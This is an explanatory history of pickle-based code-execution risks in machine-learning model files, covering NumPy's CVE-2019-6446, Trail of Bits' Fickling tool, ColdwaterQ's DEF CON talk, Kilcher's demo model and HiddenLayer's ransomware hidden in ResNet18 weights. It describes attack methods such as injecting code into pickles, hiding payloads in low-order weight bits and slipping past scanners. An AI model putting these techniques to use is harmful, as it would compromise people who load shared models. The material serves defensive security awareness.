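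Pickles saved under one version of Python did not always load under another, which made .npz files less useful for sharing data. In a mailing-list discussion of this problem, Firing (2015), in *numpy pickling problem*, thought users might be surprised that the format relied on pickles at all. Virtanen then proposed an option to turn them off. Berg (2015), in *numpy pickling problem*, liked the idea and considered refusing pickles by default, but was "not sure that is not going too far". Berg did think that people should be able to share .npy files safely.

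NumPy's developers added the option, `allow_pickle`, in version 1.10.0 later that year and left it on by default. The manual warned that loading pickled data could execute arbitrary code. The warning and the option to turn pickle loading off both predated the CVE by more than three years.

### The report and its severity

A GitHub user called nanshihui reported the problem in NumPy issue 12759, writing that an attacker could "share evil data on internet" and run commands on the machine of anyone who loaded it. The proof of concept defines a class whose `__reduce__` method names `os.system` and the command `ls`, which lists the files in a folder. It pickles an object of that class and opens the result with `numpy.load`. The file contains no array, so `numpy.load` reads it as an ordinary pickle.

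Security organizations disagreed about how serious this was. CIRCL's *CVE-2019-6446* (2019), a copy of the record kept by Luxembourg's computer incident center, lists a score of 9.8 out of 10 from the US National Vulnerability Database, which assumed the victim need not do anything, and 7.8 from the Linux company SUSE, which assumed the victim must take some action. SUSE's score fits nanshihui's scenario better because somebody has to open the file, though the higher score makes sense for a website that automatically loads whatever its users upload.

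Red Hat, another Linux company, was worried about that website. In *CVE-2019-6446 numpy* (msiddiqu, 2019), a ticket in Red Hat's bug tracker, Scott Gayou called the issue "rather hard to rate" and lowered it from Important to Moderate. Gayou thought an attack would need a custom web service that called `numpy.load` on untrusted data, which was possible but unlikely, and a brief search found no such service among the packages Red Hat supported. This test was reasonable for a company that mostly supports servers, but it didn't cover a researcher who downloads and opens a stranger's file.

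### The argument in issue 12759

Nobody in the thread denied that the code ran. One maintainer thought it "wrong to declare this a vulnerability", since `load` was working as documented and designed, and asked what the Fedora distribution did about the same feature in Python itself. That maintainer was not opposed to changing the default, however. Another wrote that the CVE "appears largely bogus", but thought NumPy should always have loaded object arrays only on request, and attributed the existing behavior to "historical reasons".

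A commenter who had used NumPy for a few years, but seldom used `load`, would "only say that it is documented" and wanted a "Big Red Warning" in the manual. The existing warning was easy to miss. In Red Hat's ticket, Gayou and a colleague, Joshua Padman, both wrote that the versions they had examined did not document the danger. Tomas Hoger then quoted the warning in the manual's description of `allow_pickle`. If two people assessing the flaw overlooked it, many ordinary users had probably never noticed it. A contributor to the thread soon added a more visible warning.

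The maintainers worried mainly about breaking other people's work. One of them supported the safer default but expected the change to be "a bit noisy" for scientists who share data within a lab or reload their own files. Users who still needed pickles could pass `allow_pickle=True`, but some older versions of NumPy lacked that option, so code that had to run on both those and newer versions would need a workaround. The maintainer suggested adding a prominent warning first, perhaps in version 1.17, and changing the behavior one or two releases later.

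Fedora's NumPy packager had meanwhile asked how to deal with the CVE. One of NumPy's developers explained that once a flaw has a CVE number, "it no longer matters whether there is any bug or not". Distributions have to show their customers that they are doing something, and companies' vulnerability-tracking tools allow little nuance. The developer added that NumPy had no customers and shouldn't necessarily give in to this pressure. Fedora's packager was not pressing hard, and offered to close Fedora's own bug report if the behavior was documented and intentional.

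Someone also asked whether anyone had disputed the CVE. According to the change history in NVD's *CVE-2019-6446*, MITRE, which maintains the catalogue, added the "disputed" label on 25 February, with a note that loading object arrays from trusted sources might be a legitimate use. SUSE had shipped a fix by then.

### The default changes without a warning period

Paul Ivanov, writing from a Bloomberg email address, had a patch ready by 30 January. AlmaLinux, a free rebuild of Red Hat's system, has a copy adapted to an older NumPy (Ivanov, 2019, *BUG*). That copy adds 29 lines and removes 15. Its main change is to switch the default from `True` to `False` in three places: in `load`, in the function that reads a single array, and in the class that opens .npz files. Most of the other changes update the documentation and tests. Ivanov called the patch "a partial mitigation". It did not change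 the default for saving, so a program using the defaults could save an object array without an error and then be unable to load it.

The maintainers changed the default in version 1.16.3 instead of waiting for 1.17. Harris (2019), in *NumPy 1.16.3 release*, announced the new default on 21 April as the first of the release's notable changes. NumPy's release notes describe it as a "backwards incompatible change" made in response to the CVE. According to the notes, 1.16 was the last series to support Python 2.7, so it received some improvements from the development version. This may be why the maintainers put the new default in a bug-fix release, since Python 2.7 users would never have received it in 1.17, but the notes do not give that reason.

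*python-numpy new security issue CVE-2019-6446* (Walser, 2019) records that a tester for Mageia, a Linux distribution, ran nanshihui's script before and after the NumPy update. With version 1.16.2, the script listed the files in the folder without any warning, but with version 1.16.3 it stopped with the error "Cannot load file containing pickled data when allow_pickle=False".

### Linux distributions patch older versions

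Many companies and universities use the NumPy that comes with their Linux distribution, which can be years old. Distributors usually copy a security fix into the old version instead of upgrading it. OSV's *SUSE-SU-2019:13951-1* (2019) dates SUSE's first update to 12 February, 68 days before NumPy's own release.

| Date in 2019 | Who changed the default | NumPy version |
|---|---|---|
| 12 February | SUSE Linux Enterprise Server 11 | 1.8.0 |
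| 12 March | SUSE Linux Enterprise Point of Sale 11 | 1.3.0 |
| 21 April | NumPy's developers | 1.16.3 |
| 5 November | Red Hat Enterprise Linux 8 | 1.14.3, and 1.14.2 for Python 2.7 |
| 14 November | Mageia 7 | Upgraded to 1.16.3 |

SUSE's *Security update for python-numpy* (2019) warned customers that the update "might break your application". Red Hat's *numpy security update* (2019) came more than nine months after the CVE and kept the Moderate rating. Fedora eventually issued an advisory too, according to OSV's *CVE-2019-6446* (2019), although its packager had been prepared to close the matter.

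SUSE's versions were older than the `allow_pickle` option, so its programmers had to add the option before they could turn it off. One version of their patch, openSUSE's *File CVE-2019-6446_allow_pickle_False.patch of Package python-numpy.5086*, blocks files that are nothing but a pickle, such as nanshihui's. But it does not change the code that reads .npy files, so a malicious object array would apparently still have loaded. The patch also creates a warning message but contains no code to display it, although SUSE had told customers that a warning would appear.

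### What stopped working

The new default broke some machine learning examples. Florida State University hosts a program that trains a Keras model on IMDB movie reviews. Its author "was getting an error about loading data", according to comments in the code. To work around the error, the program replaces `np.load` with a version that always allows pickles, loads the reviews, then restores the original function. The reviews differ in length and do not fit a rectangular grid of numbers, which is probably why the dataset needed object arrays.

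In *ValueError*, a forum thread for the deep learning course fast.ai, a student reported the same error in a lesson that also used IMDB reviews. One reported solution was to edit the library's loading code to pass `allow_pickle=True`. Almost a year after the release, swkeemink (2020) reported in *Problems with numpy.load and allow_pickle* that a research program was failing to reload its saved analyses.

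The usual remedy in these cases was to turn pickle loading back on, which restores the old risk for any file loaded that way. That is fairly safe for a course's own dataset, but the Florida State program allows pickles in every file that NumPy opens until the program restores the original function. These cases don't show how many people the change affected.

The change solved a problem for people sharing models as plain arrays, who did not have to do anything themselves. A user of Chainer, a deep learning library that could save models as .npz files, had asked its developers to refuse pickles when loading these files. In an exchange that Lightrun reproduces, the user wrote that pickle was very unsafe and "that's why can't be used to share models, you probably know it". The user had checked that the restriction did not break existing saved models. The day after NumPy's release, another participant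 pointed out that the safe behavior was now the default, and the user closed the request in July. The developers of CuPy, a version of NumPy for graphics processors, adopted the same default in version 7.0.0b2, according to PyUp's *Safety vulnerability ID*.

### Why this default could change

The CVE is the best-supported cause of the change, because NumPy's developers named it in their release notes. The timing also fits. Berg had raised the idea in 2015, and the maintainer who called the CVE largely bogus acknowledged that others had suggested the transition before. The default changed only after the CVE, and the change then took 95 days.

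It is harder to tell how much of the CVE's influence came through distributions and scanning tools. The developer who described pressure from them also argued against yielding to it. Because SUSE had updated early, NumPy already behaved differently on different systems. That could have been a reason to settle the matter, but the thread does not show that it was.

Scanning companies spread the news. Denbraver (2019), in *NumPy arbitrary code execution vulnerability*, wrote on 4 February that customers of the security company Snyk would receive alerts, though nobody knew of a real attack and there was no patch yet. Such alerts could be crude. Tenable's *RHEL 8 : numpy (RHSA-2019:3704)* describes a scanner that rated the flaw critical, although Red Hat had rated it Moderate, and that used only the version number to decide whether a machine was affected. In the thread's clearest complaint about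 a scanner, a user asked the maintainers to close the issue because a tool called Nexus IQ was still reporting NumPy as vulnerable. This shows that companies using NumPy felt pressure from scanners, but not that this pressure was the reason the default changed.

The change was also small. Arrays of plain numbers loaded as before, and Ivanov could use the existing switch, so the patch needed no new file format or restricted unpickler. This may have persuaded the maintainers, but that is an inference, since they wrote more about who would be inconvenienced than about how few people that might be. They already agreed that the safer default was better, so the CVE only had to prompt them to act.

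A CVE had less effect when a library had no safe way to load files that could be made the default. scikit-learn received a disputed CVE in 2020, but a saved scikit-learn model is a collection of Python objects, so a loader that blocked pickles would have blocked the model too. PyTorch also lacked a safe option, and its developers had to write a restricted loader before they could change the default.

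## Fickling 2021: a tool, a malicious PyTorch model and the maintainers' reply

On 25 January 2021, Trail of Bits reported its concerns about shared models to the maintainers of PyTorch and PyTorch Hub. On 15 March, the firm published its post *Never a dill moment*. It also released Fickling, a tool for examining and altering pickles, and demonstrated how to turn an ordinary PyTorch model into one that stole files.

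Researchers at Trail of Bits wrote that security specialists had known about the flaw in pickle "for quite some time". They hoped to reach machine learning practitioners, who might not know that their usual way of sharing models was risky, and security engineers, who could use the new tool. They also suggested that people shared models so readily because a trained model seems like a free byproduct. Its owner can publish it and still keep the algorithms and training data private.

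### Reading a pickle without running it

Python's pickletools module already offered a safe way to inspect a pickle. It prints the file's opcodes without running them, and Hugging Face recommends it for that purpose. But the reader still has to work out what the opcodes do together. Fickling decompiles them, which means it translates them back into ordinary Python.

Fickling has its own version of the pickle machine, which goes through the opcodes in order and keeps track of the stack, but executes them only symbolically. Where the real machine would call a function, Fickling writes a line of Python that describes the call and gives the result a name. When it reaches STOP, it has a short program that would build the same object, and it hasn't run any of the functions named in the file.

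The post's first example is a list containing the number 1, the text "2" and a dictionary that maps 3 to 4. Its pickle has fifteen opcodes. Fickling's trace option shows the machine pushing an empty list, a marker, the number and the text, then pushing an empty dictionary and putting 3 and 4 into it. Finally, the APPENDS opcode moves everything above the marker into the list. Fickling decompiles the whole pickle into a single line.

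Trail of Bits then used Fickling to insert a call that prints a greeting, and ran the same checks on both files:

| Action | Original pickle | Pickle with inserted code |
|---|---|---|
| Load it with Python | Returns the list | Prints "Hello World!", then returns the list |
| Decompile it with Fickling | `result = [1, '2', {3: 4}]` | `_var0 = eval('print("Hello World!")')`, followed by the original line |
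| Run Fickling's safety check | Finds nothing overtly unsafe, but warns that the file may still be unsafe | Calls the `eval` "almost certainly evidence of a malicious pickle file" |

The decompiled version makes the attack easy to see, even for someone who doesn't know what opcodes are. The program calls `eval`, stores the result in `_var0` and never uses it. The unused result is a leftover, like the stray `None` in Hugging Face's example. Later versions of Fickling report it as a separate warning sign. Trail of Bits' *Relishing new Fickling features for securing ML systems* (2024) describes an unused variable as much weaker evidence than an unsafe import, but useful against files designed to evade detection.

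The result for the harmless list was less helpful. Fickling found nothing wrong with it and still printed a warning not to unpickle it if it came from an untrusted source. The warning was justified, since a program that looks for suspicious calls can miss one that its developers did not think of. But a researcher who checked a stranger's model and got a clean result was left with the same advice as in Python's manual.

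Fickling now has a stricter mode, described in PyPI's *Fickling*, the tool's page on Python's package index. This mode intercepts Python's pickle module and blocks any file that imports something outside a list of machine learning library imports that Fickling's developers consider safe. Users can add imports to the list but are responsible for checking that they are safe.

This is close to the kind of restriction Trail of Bits doubted in 2021, and in 2024 the firm still called restricted unpicklers "not a foolproof solution". Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) recommended the new mode to people who already used pickle-based models, but said the best protection was to avoid pickle entirely.

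### A tool for attackers as well

Fickling can be used for both attack and defense, like the tools Slaviero released ten years earlier. A single command inserts Python code into an existing pickle, and the code runs every time someone loads the file. Unlike Slaviero's simulator, Fickling can read the binary format that Python now produces by default.

Publishing Fickling probably made attacks only slightly easier, since Sangaline had already explained how to write a malicious pickle by hand. It was more useful for showing the problem to people who doubted it, as Hugging Face later did in its documentation.

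In August 2021 the firm's researchers presented Fickling in a talk titled *Exploiting Machine Learning Pickle Files* (Harmon, Sultanik and colleagues, 2021) at the AI Village, the part of the DEF CON hacker conference that covers AI. According to the abstract published by Trail of Bits, penetration testers and red teams (people hired to act as attackers) could use Fickling to create malicious model files. The abstract lists PyTorch and spaCy, a library for analyzing text, as targets, and mentions the researchers' work on model-sharing services such as PyTorch Hub.

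The abstract therefore mainly addressed security testers, who could warn the companies that hired them. But a university researcher who downloaded models would probably never meet such a tester.

### The model that stole files

The demonstration starts from a model in PyTorch's official tutorial. Fickling inserts code into the saved model, and when a victim loads the file, the code lists everything in the current directory and sends it to a remote server. Trail of Bits expected that directory to contain private models and code, which is realistic because people often load a model from the folder they are working in.

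An attacker could also use the inserted code to change the model itself. Trail of Bits suggested that the code could check the time of day or the machine's name, language setting or internet address, and alter the model only under certain conditions. The change could range from one flipped bit in a weight to a long delay in loading. Someone who tested the model on a different machine might find nothing wrong with it. The demonstration did not include these suggestions.

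The post also raised concerns about cloud services that run customers' models, and named Microsoft's Azure ML. A malicious model could crash such a service or run code in an environment that Microsoft "likely assumed would be proprietary". If the service did not properly isolate customers' jobs from each other, the attacker might also steal other customers' models.

The post does not report testing this against Azure. The severity would depend on how well the provider separates its customers. A cloud provider that isolates each job properly already expects customers to run their own code, so a malicious pickle gives an attacker little more than an ordinary account would. The risk is greater for a service designed to run only models and whose operators believed that models were just data.

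### What the maintainers replied

The PyTorch and PyTorch Hub maintainers replied on 27 January, two days after the report. According to Trail of Bits, which is the only source for the exchange, they made these points:

- They would consider adding more warnings to PyTorch and PyTorch Hub.
- They vetted models submitted to PyTorch Hub for quality and usefulness.
- They did not run background checks on the people who published the models, and they did not carefully audit the code for security before linking to it.
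- Users were responsible for checking where a third party's model came from and whether they could trust it.

Trail of Bits had recommended a safer way of saving models and wrote that the maintainers did "not appear to be following" this advice. The maintainers did not dispute that a model file could run code.

The maintainers' position on PyTorch Hub is defensible. Loading a model through the site normally runs Python code from the linked GitHub repository, so a malicious publisher could put an attack there and leave the weights alone. Replacing pickle would not have prevented that, and properly auditing every repository's security would have taken a great deal of work.

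Trail of Bits thought leaving the matter to users was not enough, and gave two reasons. The first was typosquatting, in which an attacker publishes something under a name close to a popular one and waits for people to mistype or misread the name. This was increasingly common on pip and npm, the tools programmers use to install Python and JavaScript packages. A user can fall for it while trying to follow the maintainers' advice, because the name looks like one they trust.

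The second reason was that an attacker could tamper with a legitimate model while leaving its source code harmless. A careful user might read all the code in the repository, find nothing suspicious and then load the tampered file. Trail of Bits wrote that the only way to catch this would be to inspect the model itself with a tool like Fickling. This is the best answer to the argument that users of PyTorch Hub run the publisher's code anyway, because they can read that code but need special software to read a pickle.

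The maintainers were also asking users to do something for which they had few tools. Trail of Bits knew of no machine learning file format that included a checksum, a short number calculated from a file's contents that changes if the contents change. Its researchers noted that some libraries, such as TensorFlow, could verify a checksum after a download, but the check was off by default and took the expected value from the file's name, which an attacker could easily forge. A checksum is useful against an attacker only if the expected value comes from somewhere the attacker cannot change, because anyone who alters a model can also calculate a new checksum and store it in the file.

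Finally, Trail of Bits wrote that many people who use these libraries have no background in computer science, let alone security. It cited no survey, but the claim is plausible, since biologists and economists train models too. Such users may not realize that there is anything to check.

### The proposed fix

Trail of Bits wanted PyTorch to stop using pickle. Its researchers considered JSON, CBOR (a compact binary relative of JSON) and Protocol Buffers much safer than pickle and sufficient for encoding models. They pointed to ONNX, a format for moving models between libraries, as an example that already used Protocol Buffers.

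Trail of Bits proposed storing entire PyTorch models as JSON. PyTorch could already collect a model's weights in a `state_dict`, and Trail of Bits wrote that this dictionary would be easy to store as JSON. PyTorch would need new functions to save the model's structure, such as the number and type of layers.

The first part was sound in principle, although JSON would have been a poor choice for large models. A typical weight takes four bytes in a PyTorch file, but writing it exactly as decimal text can require nine digits, plus a sign, a decimal point and a comma. The file would be two or three times as large and slower to read. Trail of Bits had also listed two binary formats, which avoid this problem.

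The second part was harder than the post implies. The author of a PyTorch model can write any Python code in its class, including loops and conditions. A format has to store code to represent every such model, because a list of standard layers is not enough. Keras had this problem with Lambda layers. A model can also be harmful even in a safer encoding, as TensorFlow's graphs show.

PyTorch could still have helped most people without solving the second part. A safe format for weights alone would have been enough for anyone who followed its developers' advice to save only the `state_dict`.

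Trail of Bits described leaving pickle as "relatively straightforward for most frameworks" and "an easy win for security". Hugging Face was less optimistic in its documentation, calling "don't use pickle" sound advice but adding that pickle "isn't going anywhere soon" because it would take time to find a format that everyone liked and to start the change. Both could be right. Writing a new format is a small programming job, but millions of saved files and the programs that read them also have to change, and PyTorch's maintainers could not do that on their own.

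Trail of Bits' post does not mention requesting a CVE for PyTorch. PyTorch's maintainers may therefore not have faced the pressure from Linux distributions and scanning tools that NumPy's maintainers faced in 2019.

### What PyTorch's manual told users

Not long before the maintainers offered to consider additional warnings, PyTorch had changed what it told users about the security of `torch.load`. In the manual for version 1.3.1, which includes PyTorch's *Source code for torch.serialization*, the notes on the function covered graphics memory and text encoding but not security. Users could learn from the description that the function relied on "Python's unpickling facilities", but they had to know or look up what that meant.

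PyTorch's developers had added a prominent warning about pickle by version 1.5.1, before Trail of Bits made its report. The warning ended with "Only load data you trust" in bold.

Most of the warning's wording came from Python's manual, where *Warn more strongly and clearly about pickle security* (Pope, 2019) had replaced a vaguer warning on 30 August 2019. Pope also suggested signing data to detect tampering or using a safer format such as JSON. PyTorch's developers left out both suggestions. Neither would have helped much with a stranger's model file, but without them PyTorch's warning covered only what users should not do.

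Many users were also unlikely to see the warning, because the manual placed it after a long description of the function and all its parameters. People who published models were even less likely to see it, because the description of `torch.save` had no security warning. Someone who used a library that downloaded and loaded models automatically might never open either page.

PyTorch did display some warnings while a program was running. In version 1.10, released later in 2021, `torch.load` printed one message if it received an archive meant for a different loading function, and another if a model saved whole in an older format no longer matched the source code of its class. Both concerned compatibility, and the function printed nothing about security when it loaded an ordinary pickle from an unknown source.

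The security warning in the manual for version 1.10 was word for word the same as in version 1.5.1. Trail of Bits' report had not led to a stronger warning by then, at least for this function.

PyTorch did add one new warning in June 2021, to the documentation page for `torch.package`, a module that bundles a model with the code it needs. The page had carried a notice that the module was not yet publicly released, which would no longer be true in version 1.9. Lele, in *[docs] Add pickle security warning to package docs*, replaced that notice with a warning about pickle. Lele's description of the change does not mention Trail of Bits or its report. The warning could have been part of the response the maintainers had promised to consider, or simply a sensible addition to a module about to gain more users.

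### Two requests for a safer loader

Two 2021 issues on PyTorch's GitHub page, where users and developers report problems and request changes, concerned the loader itself. The change requested in issue 52181, titled "Safe way of loading only weights from *.pt file by default", would protect even people who never read the manual, because it would apply by default. Issue 52596 was about the same weakness in Python's unpickler. GitHub numbers issues and code changes in a single sequence, so both came before Lele's change, which is number 59959.

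Unlike Trail of Bits' plan, the request in issue 52181 would have let PyTorch keep pickle. A restricted loader could keep reading existing files while refusing any instruction that weights did not need. `torch.load` already had a `pickle_module` setting that let programmers replace Python's standard unpickler. But PyTorch had no restricted unpickler to supply there, and few users could have written one that would withstand the kind of escape Slaviero had demonstrated.

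The issues remained unresolved for some time. In its documentation, Hugging Face described issue 52181 as an open discussion and encouraged readers to take part. PyTorch's developers eventually added a restricted mode, and in *Add `weights_only` option to `torch.load`* they wrote that it addressed issue 52596 "to some extent". They left the mode off by default until version 2.6.

### Whether a .pth file is "just the weights"

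In May 2021, two months after Trail of Bits' post, someone asked on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, whether .pth files were "just the weights" (question 67493095). Many PyTorch users save their models with the extension .pth. Security aside, anyone who downloads such a file needs to know whether they also need the model's source code.

A PyTorch file's name does not reliably show what the file contains, because `torch.save` writes whatever object it receives under any file name. In 2021 PyTorch's manual described the .pt ending for saved arrays only as a common convention.

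The term "PyTorch file" is ambiguous too. Trail of Bits called it a common misconception that there is only one such format, and listed eight in 2024. `torch.load` could read four of them: an old tar-based format, a series of pickles placed end to end, and two kinds of ZIP file. All four contained at least one pickle, so even a .pth file described as "just the weights" could run code.

The variety of formats also made files harder to check. The unpickler ignores anything after a pickle's STOP opcode, and many programs that read ZIP files ignore anything before the archive begins. An attacker can therefore put a pickle and a ZIP archive in a polyglot, a single file that is valid in both formats. One program might read a harmless model from it and another a malicious one. In 2024, Fickling gained functions for identifying PyTorch's formats and detecting polyglots, along with a module that worked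 on PyTorch files directly. In 2021, checking a .pth file with Fickling probably meant extracting the pickle from the archive first.

The person on Stack Overflow was at an earlier stage and wanted to know what the file contained. The answer was not obvious to this person, who was already handling these files, but one question cannot show how many other users were unsure. Stack Overflow closed the question, so no one can add new answers.

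## Three demonstrations in 2022: a conference talk, a video and hidden ransomware

In 2022, three demonstrations brought the warning to different audiences. ColdwaterQ spoke to hackers at DEF CON in August, Yannic Kilcher made a video for machine learning practitioners in September, and the company HiddenLayer wrote for corporate security staff in December. Trail of Bits had already shown that a PyTorch model could steal files, so none of the three had to prove the attack was possible.

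### ColdwaterQ's talk at DEF CON

ColdwaterQ, a security engineer on NVIDIA's AI Red Team, gave the 20-minute talk *Backdooring Pickles: A decade only made things worse* on 12 August. He began with Slaviero's talk from eleven years earlier and said that little about pickle had changed. Python's warning about pickle had grown longer, but loading a pickle could still run code.

The targets had changed since 2011, however, when an attacker might send a doctored cookie to a web server. According to ColdwaterQ, machine learning libraries that saved models as pickles began to appear in 2016, and an attacker could now send a file to a person, much like a Word document with a malicious macro. He thought pickle suited models, which combine a little code with a lot of data, if one ignored that researchers would share the files.

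His date is too late for machine learning as a whole, since users of NLTK and scikit-learn were pickling models by early 2011. But it fits PyTorch, whose developers chose pickle years after both Slaviero's talk and the warning in Python's manual.

Fickling had led ColdwaterQ to the subject, but he wanted to insert code at any point in a pickle, which Fickling could not do. The code Fickling inserts leaves an extra value on the stack. This is harmless at the start of a pickle, but further in it would disrupt the instructions that follow. ColdwaterQ solved the problem with about 50 lines of Python. Pickles have no jumps, so moving the later instructions further down the file breaks nothing, provided that the inserted code removes whatever it put on the stack. Removing those values also gets rid of the stray `None` that was the only irregularity in Hugging Face's example.

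For the demonstration, he loaded a model that draws cats. He had added an agent for Mythic, a program that security testers use to control machines they have broken into. The agent connected to him while the model was still loading. He used it to open the calculator, a traditional way to prove that an attack works, and then continued viewing pictures of cats.

ColdwaterQ also published a wrapper that let other Mythic users put an agent into a pickle file. HiddenLayer's *pickle strike* dates Mythic's pickle wrapper to the same month and concludes that some security tests already included models.

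He suggested several ways to deliver such a file. An attacker could alter the models on a website or on a network drive shared by a team of data scientists, or send a data scientist a genuine research paper with a genuine, working model attached. Auditing every upload to a model hub would not stop attacks through the shared drive or the paper, because neither involves a hub.

ColdwaterQ doubted that software could reliably catch malicious pickles. Pickles have no standard file extension or opening signature, and an attacker can use any function that Python can import. A colleague had written detection rules, but they were easy to get around, and Fickling's safety check missed ColdwaterQ's own examples. Like Slaviero, ColdwaterQ advised against loaders that permit only approved functions.

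That left people who received a stranger's pickle with the manual's advice not to load it. ColdwaterQ told people who published models to release the layers as Python source code, which others can read, and the weights as plain binary data. His example script did this for PyTorch by writing the weights in NumPy's format. It called one of NumPy's internal functions because, he said, the usual one could fall back on pickle. This fallback mattered less after NumPy changed its default in 2019.

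This advice went further than the PyTorch developers' recommendation to save only the `state_dict`, which was still stored in a pickle. It was also easier to follow than Trail of Bits' plan to store whole models as JSON, because it didn't require a new way to describe a model's structure. A downloader would still have to run the publisher's code, but could read it first.

ColdwaterQ thought it unrealistic to expect people to delete six years' worth of pickled models. He recommended treating them like unsigned programs, which meant checking that nobody had altered them and sending them only over encrypted connections. He also warned that other formats, such as ONNX, probably had similar weaknesses if they allowed custom layers, though he had not tested this.

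In *Machine Learning Attack Series*, the security researcher Johann Rehberger (2022) cited Trail of Bits' post and the DEF CON talk as reasons for trying the attack. Rehberger used Fickling to insert a command into the two-year-old file of a model that generated pictures of huskies. The command ran, and the model still produced a husky.

Rehberger then considered Google Colab, an online service for running Python. Colab keeps projects separate, but many users connect their Google Drive to it, so a malicious pickle could reach their files there. Rehberger was already writing a series on attacking machine learning systems but was still surprised that pickles were compiled programs, so the danger was evidently not obvious to every specialist.

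### Kilcher's "totally harmless" model

Yannic Kilcher explains machine learning research on YouTube. Jon Krohn, introducing him on the Super Data Science podcast (*OpenAssistant*), called him one of the "huge names in our field", with over 230,000 subscribers. Kilcher's video *The hidden dangers of loading open-source AI models (ARBITRARY CODE EXPLOIT!)* came out on 2 September 2022 and lasts just under 20 minutes.

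Kilcher began with loading models from Hugging Face, something many of his viewers already did, whereas security specialists had usually started with pickle. He then moved on to PyTorch, spent almost six minutes on how pickle saves data, and used the last two minutes to explain how viewers could protect themselves.

Viewers could also try the attack, because Kilcher had uploaded a model called totally-harmless-model to Hugging Face. Its page describes it as "Just a regular old model..." and gives two lines of code for loading it. The code uses Hugging Face's Transformers library, which downloads the file and unpickles it, so the user never has to call `torch.load` or know that pickle is involved.

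According to *AI Model Security*, an article by the software security company Sonatype, loading the model also opens a web browser to a page on Kilcher's site. The page warns that just loading a model can run code on the visitor's computer.

The model, ykilcher's *totally-harmless-model*, is a version of DistilBERT, a small language model. Its file list shows that its pickle has four imports. Three rebuild the arrays of weights and the dictionary that holds them, as in any PyTorch model, and the fourth is `eval`.

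Trail of Bits had described how a stranger might publish a malicious model. Kilcher published a harmless version of one on the largest hub, and the hub's standard library downloaded it and ran its code. This showed that the risk was not limited to people who wrote their own loading code.

The video has 49,710 views by an undated count, but that doesn't measure how many people changed their habits. There is better evidence that the video influenced software. *Security scanner detecting Python Pickle files performing suspicious actions*, the PyPI page for the first release of a free pickle scanner called picklescan, uses Kilcher's model as its worked example. Its reading list includes his video and goes back to Slaviero, but omits Trail of Bits' post and ColdwaterQ's talk. The current version of the page lists all of them. The original omissions suggest that the video had reached the scanner's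 programmer when the other two warnings had not.

Hugging Face marks the model's pickle as "Unsafe" but still lets people download it. Kilcher last updated the model on 31 August 2022, according to his Hugging Face profile, and it was still available when its file list gave the pickle's age as "over 2 years". The model's page once showed 46 downloads in a month, but not every download means someone fell for the trick, because picklescan's developers use the model to test new versions of their scanner.

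Hugging Face disabled access to another of Kilcher's models, gpt-4chan, because people could use it to generate hate speech and spam, as Sonatype points out. It left up the model that runs code on people's computers, but that code only opened a warning, and the model was useful for teaching and testing.

An automated account on Hugging Face later proposed adding a safetensors copy of the model, but accepting the proposal would not have removed the pickle. The copy appears in another version of ykilcher's file list. It was the same size as the original, 265 MB, because nearly all of the original was ordinary weights.

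### HiddenLayer's ransomware in the weights

HiddenLayer sells security products for machine learning systems, so it had a commercial interest in making the threat look serious. On 6 December 2022, HiddenLayer's *Weaponizing ML Models with Ransomware* (Wickens, Janus and Bonner, 2022) presented an image classifier that started ransomware as soon as PyTorch loaded it. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files and demands payment to restore them. The researchers used it instead of the calculator program that such demonstrations usually open because they hoped a destructive program would "resonate much more with security stakeholders".

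They hid the program in the weights of ResNet18, a fairly small classifier with about 44 MB of weights. PyTorch stores each weight in 32 bits. One bit gives the sign, eight give the exponent, which sets the rough size of the number, and 23 give the fraction, which supplies the finer detail. If *f* is the whole number stored in the fraction bits and *e* is the exponent, the weight is:

±(1 + *f* / 2²³) × 2ᵉ

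Changing the lowest *n* bits of *f* therefore alters the weight by less than 2ⁿ / 2²³ of its value. Wickens and colleagues used the example of −0.0078125. Setting its last eight bits to 1 changes it by only 0.000000237, whereas setting all 23 fraction bits to 1 almost doubles it. ResNet18's largest layers have 2,359,296 weights each, which leaves plenty of room for a hidden program:

| Low-order bits replaced in each weight | Largest possible change to a weight | Space in one of the largest layers |
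|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000012% | 294.9 kB |
| 3 | 0.000083% | 884.7 kB |
| 8 | 0.003% | 2.4 MB |

The demonstration used three bits. The classifier still worked because each layer adds up many products of weights and inputs, and errors this small rarely change which label gets the highest score. Neural networks tolerate much cruder rounding, and engineers often store weights in a 16-bit format with only ten fraction bits. Wickens and colleagues did not measure the altered model's accuracy, but they cited an earlier paper, *EvilModel*, which found that such changes often do little harm.

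The altered weights could not have run the ransomware on their own. PyTorch reads weights as numbers and uses them in arithmetic; it does not collect the last three bits of each number and run them as a program. The attack needed separate code to do this, and pickle provided a way to run it. The researchers inserted the code into `data.pkl`, so it ran when `torch.load` unpickled that entry. It then recovered the hidden program from the weights and started it in memory. If someone had loaded the same weights from a format that stored only numbers, the classifier would have been very slightly altered, but the ransomware would not have run.

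Hiding ransomware in the weights therefore gave an attacker no new way into a computer. A malicious pickle could already download the ransomware or carry it directly, as ColdwaterQ's pickle had carried its agent. The advantage was that antivirus programs searching files for known malware would not recognize a program scattered across a layer's weights.

The researchers had limited success detecting hidden programs statistically, and those they detected were mostly simple scripts. An encrypted program looks random, and so do the low-order bits of ordinary weights. The researchers concluded that it was best to check the pickle, which still contained the code that starts the program.

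Fickling detected their first attempts at inserting this code. They then found a less familiar function in Python's standard library that Fickling missed, and reported the gap before they published. Fickling also gave several warnings about an unmodified PyTorch pickle, because PyTorch calls functions to rebuild its arrays. Someone who checked the ransomware model would have seen only the same warnings.

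The researchers also listed 16 ways of saving a model and marked nine, including HDF5 and ONNX, as able to run code on loading. They marked TensorFlow's SavedModel as unable to do so, although in 2023 HiddenLayer found that a SavedModel could read and write files when somebody used it.

HiddenLayer's commercial interest is a reason to be cautious about how likely such attacks were, and the post describes no real victim. It is less reason to doubt the demonstration, because the researchers published their method so others could check it. Their advice did not require buying anything. They recommended that people open downloaded models only in a sandbox, and that publishers sign their models and choose formats that cannot run code. They also released a free detection rule for malicious pickles.

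### Whether a harmless demonstration persuades

Kilcher's model somewhat supports HiddenLayer's view that a harmless demonstration may not worry people enough. *Securing LLM dependencies against serialisation attacks*, an article from Cloudsmith, which sells a package management service, uses the model to show how picklescan works. The writer says the model is "not actually malicious" and, as far as the writer knows, "doesn't do anything". It actually opens a web page, and Kilcher could have made it do something much worse. But the writer was playing down only this one file, and the article urges readers to avoid pickle and block risky formats.

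Hugging Face's label could have a similar effect. If people often see "Unsafe" on models that researchers made as demonstrations, they may start to ignore it. Nobody appears to have tested this.

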